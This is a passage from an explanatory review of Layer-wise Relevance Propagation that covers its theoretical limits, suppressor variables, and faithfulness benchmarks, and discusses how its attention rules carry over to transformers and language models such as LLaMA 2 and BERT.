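Their argument starts from the second step of the derivation. In a deep network, a hidden neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above it, and its slope can change whenever a neuron in those layers switches on or off. The expansion is therefore only exact if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge this region, and nothing in the rules keeps the root point inside it. They also calculated the root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small three-layer network with random weights. Under LRP-γ with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, which is a necessary condition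 for sharing its region. Nearly 14% gave exactly the same network output as the input, so moving to them explained nothing about the score. Because the network was untrained, the result is a counterexample, not an estimate of how often the problem occurs in practice, though the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

Sixt and Landgraf show that if the root point lies in the same region as the input and stays fixed within that region, the procedure reduces to the gradient times the difference between input and root. This is closely related to gradient times input, whose noise the theory was meant to avoid. If the root point instead moves with the input within the region, the result can be almost anything. A neuron's share has the form *w · (a − ã)*, where *a* is its activation and *ã* the root value. With a fixed root, raising *a* by 1 raises the share by *w*. If the root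 moves by 0.5 whenever *a* moves by 1, the share rises by only half as much. The next expansion down uses this slope, so the choice of how the root moves can change the relevance of every layer below.

Samek and colleagues give the best answer to this in an earlier text. They concede that the true relevance function is complicated, but defend using a constant in the approximation. For LRP-γ, they show that the supposed constant depends on the activations only through two nested sums, which dilute the influence of any single activation. If one accepts this, a root point only has to keep its own neuron on the active side, and the regions of the rest of the network don't matter. But the argument is informal and does not bound the error. Deep Taylor decomposition is thus a reasonable way to design a rule for one neuron with known input ranges, but it does not prove that a chain of such rules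 gives the right map for a deep network.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, derive guarantees that need no root points. They write LRP as a product of matrices, as in the chain rule, but replace the derivatives with the proportions in which each neuron distributes its relevance. For the αβ rule, their limits on relevance don't depend on the size of the weights, unlike the corresponding limits for gradients. With β = 0, the z+ case, every relevance score lies between zero and the whole output. With β = 1, the limit on total positive relevance quadruples with each layer and reaches about 524,000 times the output after ten layers, with negative relevance offsetting the excess. Real maps may stay far below that, but because the limit is so high, a large relevance can't be read as a large part of the score. Binder,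 who helped invent LRP, and his co-authors still describe the theory behind its properties as "insufficiently understood".

### Many divisions, one total

Conservation allows infinitely many ways to divide the score among the pixels, including absurd ones. Montavon and colleagues give two examples, one that spreads the score evenly over all pixels of every image and one that gives the entire score to the first pixel. Neither map has negative values, so requiring positivity doesn't exclude them. Requiring conservation at each neuron forces relevance to follow the network's connections, but for a neuron with 100 inputs, 99 of the shares can still be chosen freely.

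Part of the freedom comes from features that only matter together. The neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 if either is 0. When both are 1, LRP-0 gives each input the full score of 1 and the bias −1, while the z+ rule, applied to the inputs alone, gives each input 0.5. The function doesn't determine which is correct, because the two inputs produce the output jointly. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) rewrites many methods, including the αβ rule and deep Taylor decomposition, as ways of allocating the effects of single features and the joint effects of groups to individual features, each method with its own weights.

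A relevance score also depends on the choice of what to compare the input with. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that LRP-0 and gradient times input both implicitly compare the input with zero. What zero means depends on how the software encodes the picture. Suppose brightness *x* runs from 0 to 1 and the classifier's output is 4x. A mid-grey pixel, at x = 0.5, has a relevance of 2. If brightness is recoded as u = 2x − 1, which runs from −1 to 1, the same output is written 2u + 2. The picture and the output are unchanged, but the grey pixel now has the value 0 and therefore a relevance of 0.

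Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, are the only division of a model's output among its features that satisfies four particular axioms. Sixt and Landgraf point out that deep Taylor decomposition has no such uniqueness theorem. But the Shapley theorem applies only after the user has defined what a group of features is worth without the others, and different definitions give different shares.

### A feature that cancels noise

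Suppose a network could divide its score in a way that everyone accepted. A feature with high relevance might still have nothing to do with the class. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use a classifier with two features. The class *z* is either 1 or −1. The first feature is a noisy measurement of it, x1 = z + η, and the second records only the noise, x2 = η. On its own, x2 is useless for telling the classes apart. Together, the two features allow a perfect classifier:

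f = x1 − x2 = z + η − η = z

Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable. If z = 1 and η = 3, the features are 4 and 3, and LRP-0 gives them relevances of 4 and −3. If z = 1 and η = −2, the features are −1 and −2, with relevances of −1 and 2. The score is 1 both times, but in the second case the informative feature appears to count against the class and the pure noise appears to count for it.

The example also holds when the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical, a case Wilming and colleagues analyse. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the best possible classifier gives the informative feature a weight of 0.70 and the suppressor a weight of −0.71. Showing only the features with the highest relevance would not remove the suppressor.

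Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model subtracts the part of blood pressure that age explains, so age gets relevance. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might then reject a good model. In photographs, lighting and weather could get relevance in the same way, because a model can use them to correct other features.

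A different root point would remove the problem. In the first numerical example, (3, 3) is a root, because 3 − 3 = 0, and it contains the noise without the signal. The input differs from it by 1 in x1 and 0 in x2, so deep Taylor decomposition gives x1 the whole score and x2 nothing. But the weights alone don't determine this root point, so one has to estimate from data how the features vary together. If x1 and x2 were independent and each carried information about the class, the same weights of 1 and −1 would mean the model was adding up two pieces of evidence.

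In the simulations of *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and most other methods failed to dismiss the suppressors. The paper says the effect on relevance maps in real applications is hard to estimate and probably varies by field.

### Three readings of "this feature matters"

The suppressor's relevance of −3 is no arithmetical mistake, since the model does subtract x2. It misleads only someone who takes it as a fact about the class. "This feature matters" can mean that the feature contributed to the score, that changing it would change the answer, or that it is truly associated with the class. The examples above separate these meanings, as does an informative feature that the network has never learned to use:

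| Feature | LRP-0 relevance | Effect of setting it to 0 | Associated with the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 in the worked network | −1 | None | Depends on the data |
| Either input of the saturated function | 0 | None alone, but the score falls from 1 to 0 if both go | Depends on the data |
| Suppressor with η = 3 | −3 | Score rises from 1 to 4 | No |
| Informative feature with zero weight | 0 | None | Yes |

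An LRP relevance score describes how much an input feature, such as a pixel, contributed to the classifier's output. That contribution depends on the propagation rule and the point of comparison, so "this pixel contributed 3" is incomplete without them.

For the second reading, LRP-0 is reliable only for changes so small that no neuron switches on or off, and the other rules are not guaranteed to be reliable even then. A feature can also have positive relevance without affecting the classifier's probabilities. Suppose the logits for the stop-sign photograph are 6, 3 and 1, and its brightness contributes 2 to each. Brightness then has a relevance of 2 for "stop", but removing it leaves logits of 4, 1 and −1, which give the same probabilities because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

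The effect on the score also depends on what changes. Editing only the suppressor's recorded value from 3 to 5 lowers the score from 1 to −1 and flips the answer. If the noise itself rises from 3 to 5, both features rise together and the score stays at 1. Haufe and colleagues therefore question whether one should say that such a model "uses" the feature at all.

The third reading requires information about the data that LRP is not given. Haufe and colleagues apply this to hiring. If an applicant's sex has high relevance, the model may be discriminating, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another feature, such as a biased test score. The relevance map can look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the features and the outcome are related.

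## Do relevance maps show what the network uses?

Relevance maps only partly show what the network uses. On convolutional image networks, LRP usually finds the regions that matter to the output better than the gradient does. But under several popular LRP rules, the map hardly changes when one computes it for a different class or replaces the weights in the network's upper layers with random numbers. Nobody knows the correct map for a trained network, so every test of faithfulness relies on a substitute for it, and the choice of substitute affects which method scores best.

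### Removing the most relevant regions

If a map is faithful, destroying the regions it ranks highest should quickly lower the class score. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, built a deletion test on this idea. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by relevance. Then they replaced the squares with random colours, one at a time from the top of the ranking, and recorded the score after each step. Their measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average drop:

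AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k [f(x_0) − f(x_k)], for k from 0 to L, averaged over all images

Here *x_0* is the original image and *x_k* is the image after *k* replacements. Suppose the logit for "stop" starts at 6 and falls to 3, 2 and 1 over three replacements. The drops from the starting value are 0, 3, 4 and 5, and the AOPC is their average, 3. With a worse ranking, the logit might stay at 6 after the first replacement and then fall to 5 and 1, for an AOPC of 1.5. Both sequences end at the same logit, but the first ranking placed the important squares earlier.

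The test used 5,040 images from each of three collections. SUN397 and MIT Places contain scenes, and ILSVRC2012 contains mostly objects. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares in each image, or 15.7% of its area, and repeated this ten times with new random colours. They compared LRP with sensitivity maps, which show the size of the gradient, and with deconvolution, an older method that sends signals back through the weights and discards negative ones at each ReLU. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. LRP-ε, with ε at 0.01 and 100, did slightly better than the αβ rule with α = 2.

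This was a fairly easy test for LRP, which some of the same researchers had invented. A sensitivity map measures the effect of tiny changes, so there is little reason to expect it to predict the effect of destroying a whole square. The test also left out gradient times input and integrated gradients, which are closer competitors to LRP.

On SUN397, the sensitivity maps did worse than a random ordering of the squares. The classifier was trained on MIT Places, and on test images from that collection they at first did clearly better than random. Samek and colleagues suggest that the gradient is unreliable for images unlike the training data and that this affects LRP less. That would be useful for anomaly detection, but the evidence is one comparison between two collections of scenes.

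The main objection to deletion tests is that they create unnatural images. A photograph covered with squares of coloured noise resembles nothing in the training data, so the score may fall because the network handles noise badly, not because it has lost information it was using. Samek and colleagues chose random colours because they count a region as highly relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. But averaging over ten unnatural images doesn't show how the network would treat a natural image without the region.

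Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, reduced the problem by replacing the 30 most relevant patches of each image with patches from a blurred copy, which keeps the colours but removes the texture. They averaged their results over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. So did guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU. The LRP result therefore doesn't depend on coloured noise. Binder and colleagues acknowledge, however, that partly blurred images are still somewhat implausible and that other replacements would give different measurements.

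Another approach is to replace the most relevant pixels in every training image with an average colour, train a new network on the altered images and measure how much less accurate it is than the original. The altered images are then familiar to the network being tested. But *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) points out that the new network isn't the one whose decisions the maps explained. If the maps correctly showed that the old network relied on the red border of a stop sign, the new one could learn to use the lettering instead and be just as accurate. In the original retraining study, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random.

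### Images with a known answer

Arras and colleagues avoided altering images by constructing a task in which they knew where the relevant information was. Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 computer-generated pictures of three to ten simple shapes on a grey surface. A Relation Network, which combines image features with an encoding of the question, answers questions about the pictures, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. For 39,761 simple questions, the answer depends on a single object, so a good map should concentrate its relevance on that object. The comparison used only the 98.2% of simple questions that the network answered correctly.

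Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls on the target object. Rank accuracy compares positions only. If the target covers 200 pixels and 150 of the 200 most relevant pixels lie on it, the rank accuracy is 75%. These are the averages for LRP and its usual competitors:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, z+ with the bounded rule at the pixels | 85% | 72% |
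| LRP, z+ in every layer | 80% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 53% |
| Guided backpropagation | 58% | 53% |
| Gradient | 49% | 34% |
| Gradient times input | 43% | 31% |
| Grad-CAM | 9% | 17% |

LRP's lead depended on which propagation rule was used. LRP-ε did very poorly when applied in every layer, although it had been slightly ahead in the 2015 deletion test. A composite with LRP-ε in the last three layers matched the best setting or came slightly below it, while using LRP-ε in all fully connected layers was consistently worse.

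The figures are also inflated, because Arras and colleagues used the benchmark itself to pick the best variant of every method. Someone explaining a real photograph can't tune a method this way, because they don't know the target. Integrated gradients reached 71% with an average colour as its baseline but only 27% with a black image, the usual choice. They also tried ten ways of merging the three colour channels, and the best mass accuracies came from squaring the relevance values. Squaring makes a map look more concentrated. If the target has a relevance of 3 and everything else has 1, the target's share is 75% before squaring and 90% after.

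For 100,000 harder questions, which involve comparisons, counting and spatial relations, more than one target is reasonable. Arras and colleagues kept the tuned settings, left out the counting questions and used only correct answers. LRP still placed 82% of its relevance on the strictest target.

The network may also use evidence outside the object that determines the answer. For example, it might recognise a shape partly from its shadow, which the benchmark counts as background. To check whether this affected the results, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. LRP's mass accuracy on these questions was 87%, close to the 85% for all simple questions, so shadows and similar clues probably didn't distort the results much. When LRP's relevance missed the target, it mostly fell on other objects, and about 96% of all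 relevance fell on some object in the picture.

LRP's mass accuracy also depended on the network's confidence, rising to 90% for answers with a confidence above 99.999%. A diffuse map may therefore result from the network's low confidence as well as from an inaccurate method. Arras and colleagues suggest that a network that does not single out one object might spread its relevance over several.

A rule can do well on CLEVR-XAI and still fail to distinguish the evidence for "cat" from the evidence for "dog" in an ordinary image classifier. Arras and colleagues always explained the answer that the network gave, and they changed which objects were relevant by changing the question. The question enters the Relation Network before its fully connected layers, so a new question changes the activations there, and the relevance changes with them. An ordinary classifier has no question. It detects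 the features of both animals in the same pass, and only the last layers turn them into separate scores, so the activations are the same whichever class is being explained.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested how much maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and compared the new maps with the original ones. A map that stays the same can't be explaining what the network learned. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf later found a bug in the code that exaggerated this last result, but they confirmed that randomising the last layer leaves guided backpropagation's maps unchanged.)

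The researchers did not test LRP itself, but they did test gradient times input, which is equivalent to LRP-0. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird in a photograph was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute relevance stayed similar. But when the ranking included signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradient by the image, so even a gradient of pure noise produces a noisy copy of the picture.

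Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training set. These networks had learned nothing general about digits, yet the digits were still clearly visible in their gradient times input maps. A map can therefore look sensible even when the network is useless. An edge detector, which involves no network, produces similar pictures.

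Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied the test to LRP and found a deeper problem. Under the z+ rule, the maps stayed almost the same even after they had randomised some of the convolutional layers. Their explanation starts by writing the backward pass as a chain of matrices. The matrix *Z_l* has a column for every neuron in layer *l* + 1, and the column lists the shares of that neuron's relevance that go to each neuron in layer *l*:

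R^(1) = Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_(L−1) · R^(L)

Under the z+ rule, the matrix of relevance shares has no negative entries, and each of its columns adds up to 1. Passing relevance back one layer therefore averages the matrix's columns, and repeated averaging removes differences.

Take a network with two neurons in every layer. The first neuron always sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, and the second neuron sends 40% and 60%. Compare a pass that starts with a relevance of 1 on the first output neuron with one that starts on the second:

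| Layers passed | Start on first output | Start on second output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.30 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |

After ten layers, the gap is below 0.00001, so the maps for the two outputs, say "cat" and "dog", are practically identical. Changing the weights in the top layer would make no visible difference either, because it only changes the starting point for the layers below.

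Sixt and colleagues prove the general case for infinite sequences of non-negative matrices that converge to a limit, provided that the limit has no zero columns and no two of its columns are orthogonal. The product of the matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector *c*. Multiplying it by any starting relevance gives a multiple of *c*, so the upper layers can change only the map's overall strength or sign. Heatmaps usually show rescaled values, which hides the strength as well.

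Real networks have a limited number of layers, and convolutions connect only nearby positions, which slows the averaging. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured how far it goes in practice. They left the network intact, inserted two random sets of relevance values at an upper layer, passed both down and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Under the z+ rule, the median similarity was within a millionth of 1 even in a network with six layers. They also compared the map for an image's correct class with the map for a random class, on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper network with skip connections that carry activations past some of its layers. For the rules that converge, the two maps were almost identical. The findings differ by rule:

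| Rule | Do later layers and the class affect the map? |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Yes, as with gradient times input |
| z+ in every layer | Hardly, by theorem and measurement |
| w² and bounded rules | The theorem covers them too, since their shares are never negative |
| αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | Hardly, by measurement only |
| αβ with α = 5, β = 4 | Somewhat on VGG-16, less on ResNet-50 |
| LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, αβ with α = 1 or 2 in the convolutional layers | On VGG-16 they change how strong each area is but not the detail within it; on ResNet-50 the problem remains |

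The theorem doesn't cover rules with negative shares, such as the αβ rule with β above zero. Very large values of α and β avoid the convergence but give noisy maps. The table has no row for LRP-γ, which Sixt and colleagues did not test. LRP-γ should behave much like the z+ rule when γ is large.

The composite does better on VGG-16 because that network has several fully connected layers, where LRP-0 can separate the classes before the averaging starts. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer. Below it, an average-pooling layer gives every position the same starting values, and the convolutions that follow mix relevance across most of the grid because the grid is so small.

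### The reply

Binder and colleagues, several of whom had developed LRP, argue that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods. Guided backpropagation and LRP did badly on it but well in their blurring test, so at least one of the tests must be misleading.

Their first argument concerns noise. Researchers often compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which multiplies a term for average brightness by a term for shared structure:

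(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here *σ_AB* is the covariance of the two maps, *σ_A²* and *σ_B²* are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method can thus pass by producing noise unrelated to the network. The gradient of a deep ReLU network resembles noise, which may partly explain why it passes.

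Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when some of a network's layers are randomised. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, random layers above them can't make the output depend on it, so its relevance should stay near zero. In networks with skip connections, much of the computation bypasses a randomised layer. When the researchers randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits stayed strongly correlated with the original logits, so it was correct that the LRP map barely changed.

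Even without skip connections, strongly active neurons tend to remain important. Binder and colleagues consider two equally large groups of neurons that feed the same neuron through random weights. They prove that if every activation in one group is at least five times as large as any in the other, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 6%. Random upper layers therefore still draw mainly on the regions that were most active before.

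*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects and trained separate networks to classify different ones. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. When an image contains only one object, even a good method may have few other places to assign relevance.

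The reply shows that a lower similarity score doesn't make one method better than another. Binder and colleagues would use the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on a map, and they accept that a map should respond when the network's behaviour changes. But the reply doesn't answer the z+ rule's failure in the cosine test, because that test changed no weights, and it doesn't explain why the maps for two classes should be nearly identical. Arras and colleagues report that they saw no harm from convergence in their 12-layer network and suggest that it may matter mainly in very deep ones. That is hard to reconcile with the result for six layers. A likelier explanation is that their benchmark doesn't include maps for two different answers to the same question.

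### Maps of adversarial inputs

Adversarial inputs can also test whether maps follow the decision, because they change the network's answer while barely changing the image. Dieter and Zisgen (2023) reasoned that different decisions should have different explanations. In *Evaluation of the Explanatory Power Of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation using Adversarial Examples*, they compared LRP maps of images with maps of their adversarial versions, using several propagation rules. They could not clearly tell the two sets apart by the maps' contours or by a statistical analysis of the relevance values.

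The result counts against trying to spot an attack by looking at a heatmap. It is weaker evidence that LRP is unfaithful, because an attack can change the score a lot while barely changing each pixel's contribution. In the example from the introduction, shifting every input by 0.007 changes the score by 10.5, but an input with a value of 0.5 and a weight of 0.01 contributes 0.00507 instead of 0.005, a difference of 1.4%. For a linear score like this one, the correct map for any fixed class would look almost the same before and after the attack.

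A clear difference would have to come mostly from starting the backward pass at the new class. A rule whose maps hardly depend on the class can't produce that difference, so the convergence that Sixt and colleagues describe could explain some of what Dieter and Zisgen found. LRP-0 and LRP-ε with a small ε should be more sensitive to the change of class, but noise in their maps may hide the difference.

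*Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a version of the test that gives a clearer answer because the attack is confined to one part of the image. The cause of the new decision is then in a known place, so one can check whether the map points there. The paper did not test LRP.

### Where the comparison stands

Recent papers have not settled which method is best. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) starts from the finding that randomising a network's weights barely changes the maps from many methods that alter the backward pass. It proposes that these maps represent the input information the network used rather than the importance of each input. This would fit older results in which LRP often located the right object but sometimes did not show which class the evidence supported.

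Researchers also still use the randomisation test, despite the objections of Binder and colleagues. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it to check a new method, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists failure on such tests as a common result of modifying the backward pass. Others use LRP as a practical tool, such as Delzer and Bender (2026) in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*. They use its maps to look for misleading features in training data, without comparing them with other methods' maps.

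The choice of rule therefore depends on the purpose. The z+ rule, with the bounded rule at the pixels, has the best results on CLEVR-XAI for finding the object behind an answer. A composite is better for separating the evidence for two classes, but it may not be enough on a network like ResNet-50. Most of these findings come from convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2019.

For a relevance-based detector, the choice of layer matters as well as the rule. Pixel relevance under the z+ rule has passed through the whole chain of matrices, so it mostly reflects activations in the lower layers and contains little information about how the network reached its decision. Relevance in a late layer has passed through only a few matrices and should keep more of that information. This is a reason to build detectors on concept relevance vectors from late layers instead of heatmaps.

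## Does the method work on transformers and language models?

LRP works on transformers, the networks used in language models and many newer image classifiers, but only with extra rules. With these rules, it usually beats gradient-based methods in deletion tests, and researchers now use it to find the neurons responsible for a language model's behaviour. They still disagree about how relevance should pass through attention, the operation that distinguishes transformers from other networks.

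### Where the older rules break

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a word or patches of an image, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Attention layers move information between tokens. They compute a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v* from each token. An attention head compares the query of token *j* with every key, turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values:

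A_ji = softmax over i of (q_j · k_i / √d)

o_j = Σ_i A_ji v_i

Here *d* is the length of a key. The rules for convolutional networks assume that a neuron's weights are fixed numbers, but the attention weights *A_ji* depend on the input, and so do the values they multiply. For example, in the product 2 × 3 = 6, gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 on ReLU networks, gives each factor the full 6, so the total relevance doubles to 12.

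Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out the error for a whole attention head. If the match scores and the tokens' numbers *x* both average zero under the attention weights, then:

relevance of inputs = relevance of outputs + 2 Σ_j Cov_j(scores, x) · ∂f/∂o_j

The extra term depends on the covariance between the scores and the numbers they weight. The head computes the scores from those same numbers, so the covariance is unlikely to be zero.

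Layer normalisation has the opposite effect and makes relevance vanish. It subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by the square root of their variance plus a small constant *c*. It turns 1 and 3 into −1 and 1, and does the same to 2 and 6. Scaling all the inputs together therefore changes the output very little, and the total of gradient times input measures how much the output responds to such scaling. Only the fraction *c*/(*c* + variance) of the relevance survives, which is about one millionth for a variance of 1 and a typical *c* of 0.000001. Unlike batch normalisation, layer normalisation recomputes the mean and variance for every input, so it can't be fused into a neighbouring layer.

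Softmax causes a third difficulty because it produces equal, nonzero weights even when all match scores are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from any input. Together, these errors can be severe. On a transformer that classified handwritten digits, Ali and colleagues found that the summed relevance scores from gradient times input were almost anticorrelated with the network's output.

### Freezing the attention weights

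Ali and colleagues solved the first two problems by treating the troublesome quantities as constants during the backward pass. With fixed attention weights, a head is an ordinary linear layer, and the proportional formula applies to each component of the values:

R(v_i) = Σ_j (A_ji v_i / Σ_k A_jk v_k) · R(o_j)

Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two tokens with values of 4 and 8. Its output is 3 + 2 = 5, so if the output has a relevance of 5, the first token receives 3 and the second receives 2.

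Their rule for layer normalisation fixes the number it divides by, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean:

R_i = Σ_j x_i (δ_ij − 1/N) / (x_j − mean) · R_j

Here *N* is the number of values in the group, and *δ_ij* is 1 if *i* = *j* and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and each output has a relevance of 1, the inputs get relevances of −1 and 3, so the total stays at 2. In practice, a programmer only has to set the software to treat the fixed quantities as constants when differentiating, then multiply the gradient by the input.

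Ali and colleagues tested the rules by starting with a text of blank tokens, restoring the words from most to least relevant and averaging the probability of the correct class across the steps. On film-review sentences, gradient times input scored 0.847, the attention rule alone 0.855, the normalisation rule alone 0.907 and both rules together 0.908, so most of the gain came from the normalisation rule. The combination had the best score on all nine datasets, which included molecules and digits as well as text.

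When the attention weights are frozen, queries and keys get no relevance, so the map shows which information a head passed on but not why the head selected it. Published comparisons with "LRP" on transformers also need checking, because some early code was incomplete. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that this code applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward layers, the layers of ordinary neurons between them.

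### AttnLRP: sending relevance through attention

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, include the queries and keys. They derive three rules from deep Taylor decomposition. For a matrix product *O* = *AV*, such as attention weights times values, each product of two numbers shares its relevance equally between them:

R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip / (2·O_jp + ε) · R(O_jp)

The formula for *V_ip* is the same except that it sums over *j*. For softmax, with inputs *x* and outputs *s*:

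R(x_i) = x_i · (R(s_i) − s_i · Σ_k R(s_k))

The division in a normalisation layer passes relevance on unchanged:

R(x_i) = R(y_i)

This last rule agrees with the one from Ali and colleagues, which Achtibat and colleagues thereby derive from theory.

In the example above, the two values now get 1.5 and 1 instead of 3 and 2, and the two attention weights get the other 1.5 and 1. Match scores of about 1.1 and 0 produce those weights, so the softmax rule assigns a relevance of 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) ≈ −0.41 to the first score and 0 to the second. The first result is negative because the head gave more weight to the token with the lower value, which lowered its output to 5 from the 6 that equal attention would give. Of the 2.5 that reached the weights, the match scores receive −0.41 in total, and the other 2.91 goes to a hidden bias that stands for softmax's default output.

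Achtibat and colleagues assign this relevance to the bias rather than counting it as lost, and report that forcing strict conservation on softmax can make the calculation numerically unstable. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same softmax approximation in a related method and measures how much relevance goes missing. Biases absorbed about 2.3% in each layer. At the input, the gap between total relevance and the logit was 0.73 on a normalised scale, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. Relevance in transformers is therefore meant to add up to the score, but is not guaranteed to.

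Achtibat and colleagues' main test was a deletion test in two orders, once starting with the most relevant parts of the input and once with the least relevant. The score is the area between the two resulting curves, so higher is better. ViT-B-16 is an image classifier, and LLaMA 2-7B is a language model from 2023:

| Method | ViT-B-16, photographs | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia |
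|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Frozen attention, LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Frozen attention, LRP-γ | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP came first in every column. On the image classifier, it used LRP-γ in the linear layers, and the older method nearly matched it when given the same rule. Noise was the main problem on that model, and the new attention rules added little. On the language model, both methods used LRP-ε, so the differences come from the new attention rules.

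Achtibat and colleagues also checked whether the most relevant token was inside the marked answer to a reading question. For Mixtral 8x7b, a language model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward layers, AttnLRP's top token was inside the answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for frozen attention. For the simpler Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%. The test assumes that the model relied only on the marked answer.

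Newer work supports the finding that LRP works on transformers. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compared attribution methods on transformers that read gene-activity data, and LRP was the most faithful on every architecture. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the AttnLRP rules while a model is answering, to reduce made-up content. However, the rules may be incomplete. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that transformer explanations also need to attribute relevance to token positions.

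### Comparison with leaving out one token

The most direct way to find out whether a model depends on a token is to remove it and see how far the output falls:

LOO_i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

This leave-one-out score needs a separate run of the model for every token, so a method that approximates it in one backward pass would be valuable. In a purely linear model, LRP-0 reproduces it exactly. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, tested how close LRP comes in BERT-base, an older 12-layer language model, on short sentences (SST) and full film reviews (IMDB). They correlated each token's relevance with its leave-one-out score and also ran a deletion test in both orders:

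| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion score, SST | Deletion score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

You et al. blame two steps in AttnLRP. One is the rule that splits relevance equally between the factors of a product, because the result depends on how the software groups the factors. For example, if the program computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by first multiplying 2 by 3, the rule gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 gets 12 instead. Leave-one-out gives 24 to every factor in both cases, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

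The same thing happened in a small digit classifier with attention but no softmax, where the order of the matrix products doesn't affect the result. You et al. ran it in both orders with identical weights. The two sets of AttnLRP relevances had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and their correlations with leave-one-out scores were 0.07 and −0.07.

The other step is softmax. Its rule relies on the slope at the current match scores, which may be a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed entirely. They tried skipping softmax and sending all relevance through the values, which amounts to going back to frozen attention. When applied to single layers or groups of layers, this change helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in the early ones. They present this as a diagnosis, not a solution, and suggest treating a larger part of the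 attention block as one step, much as one fuses batch normalisation with a neighbouring layer.

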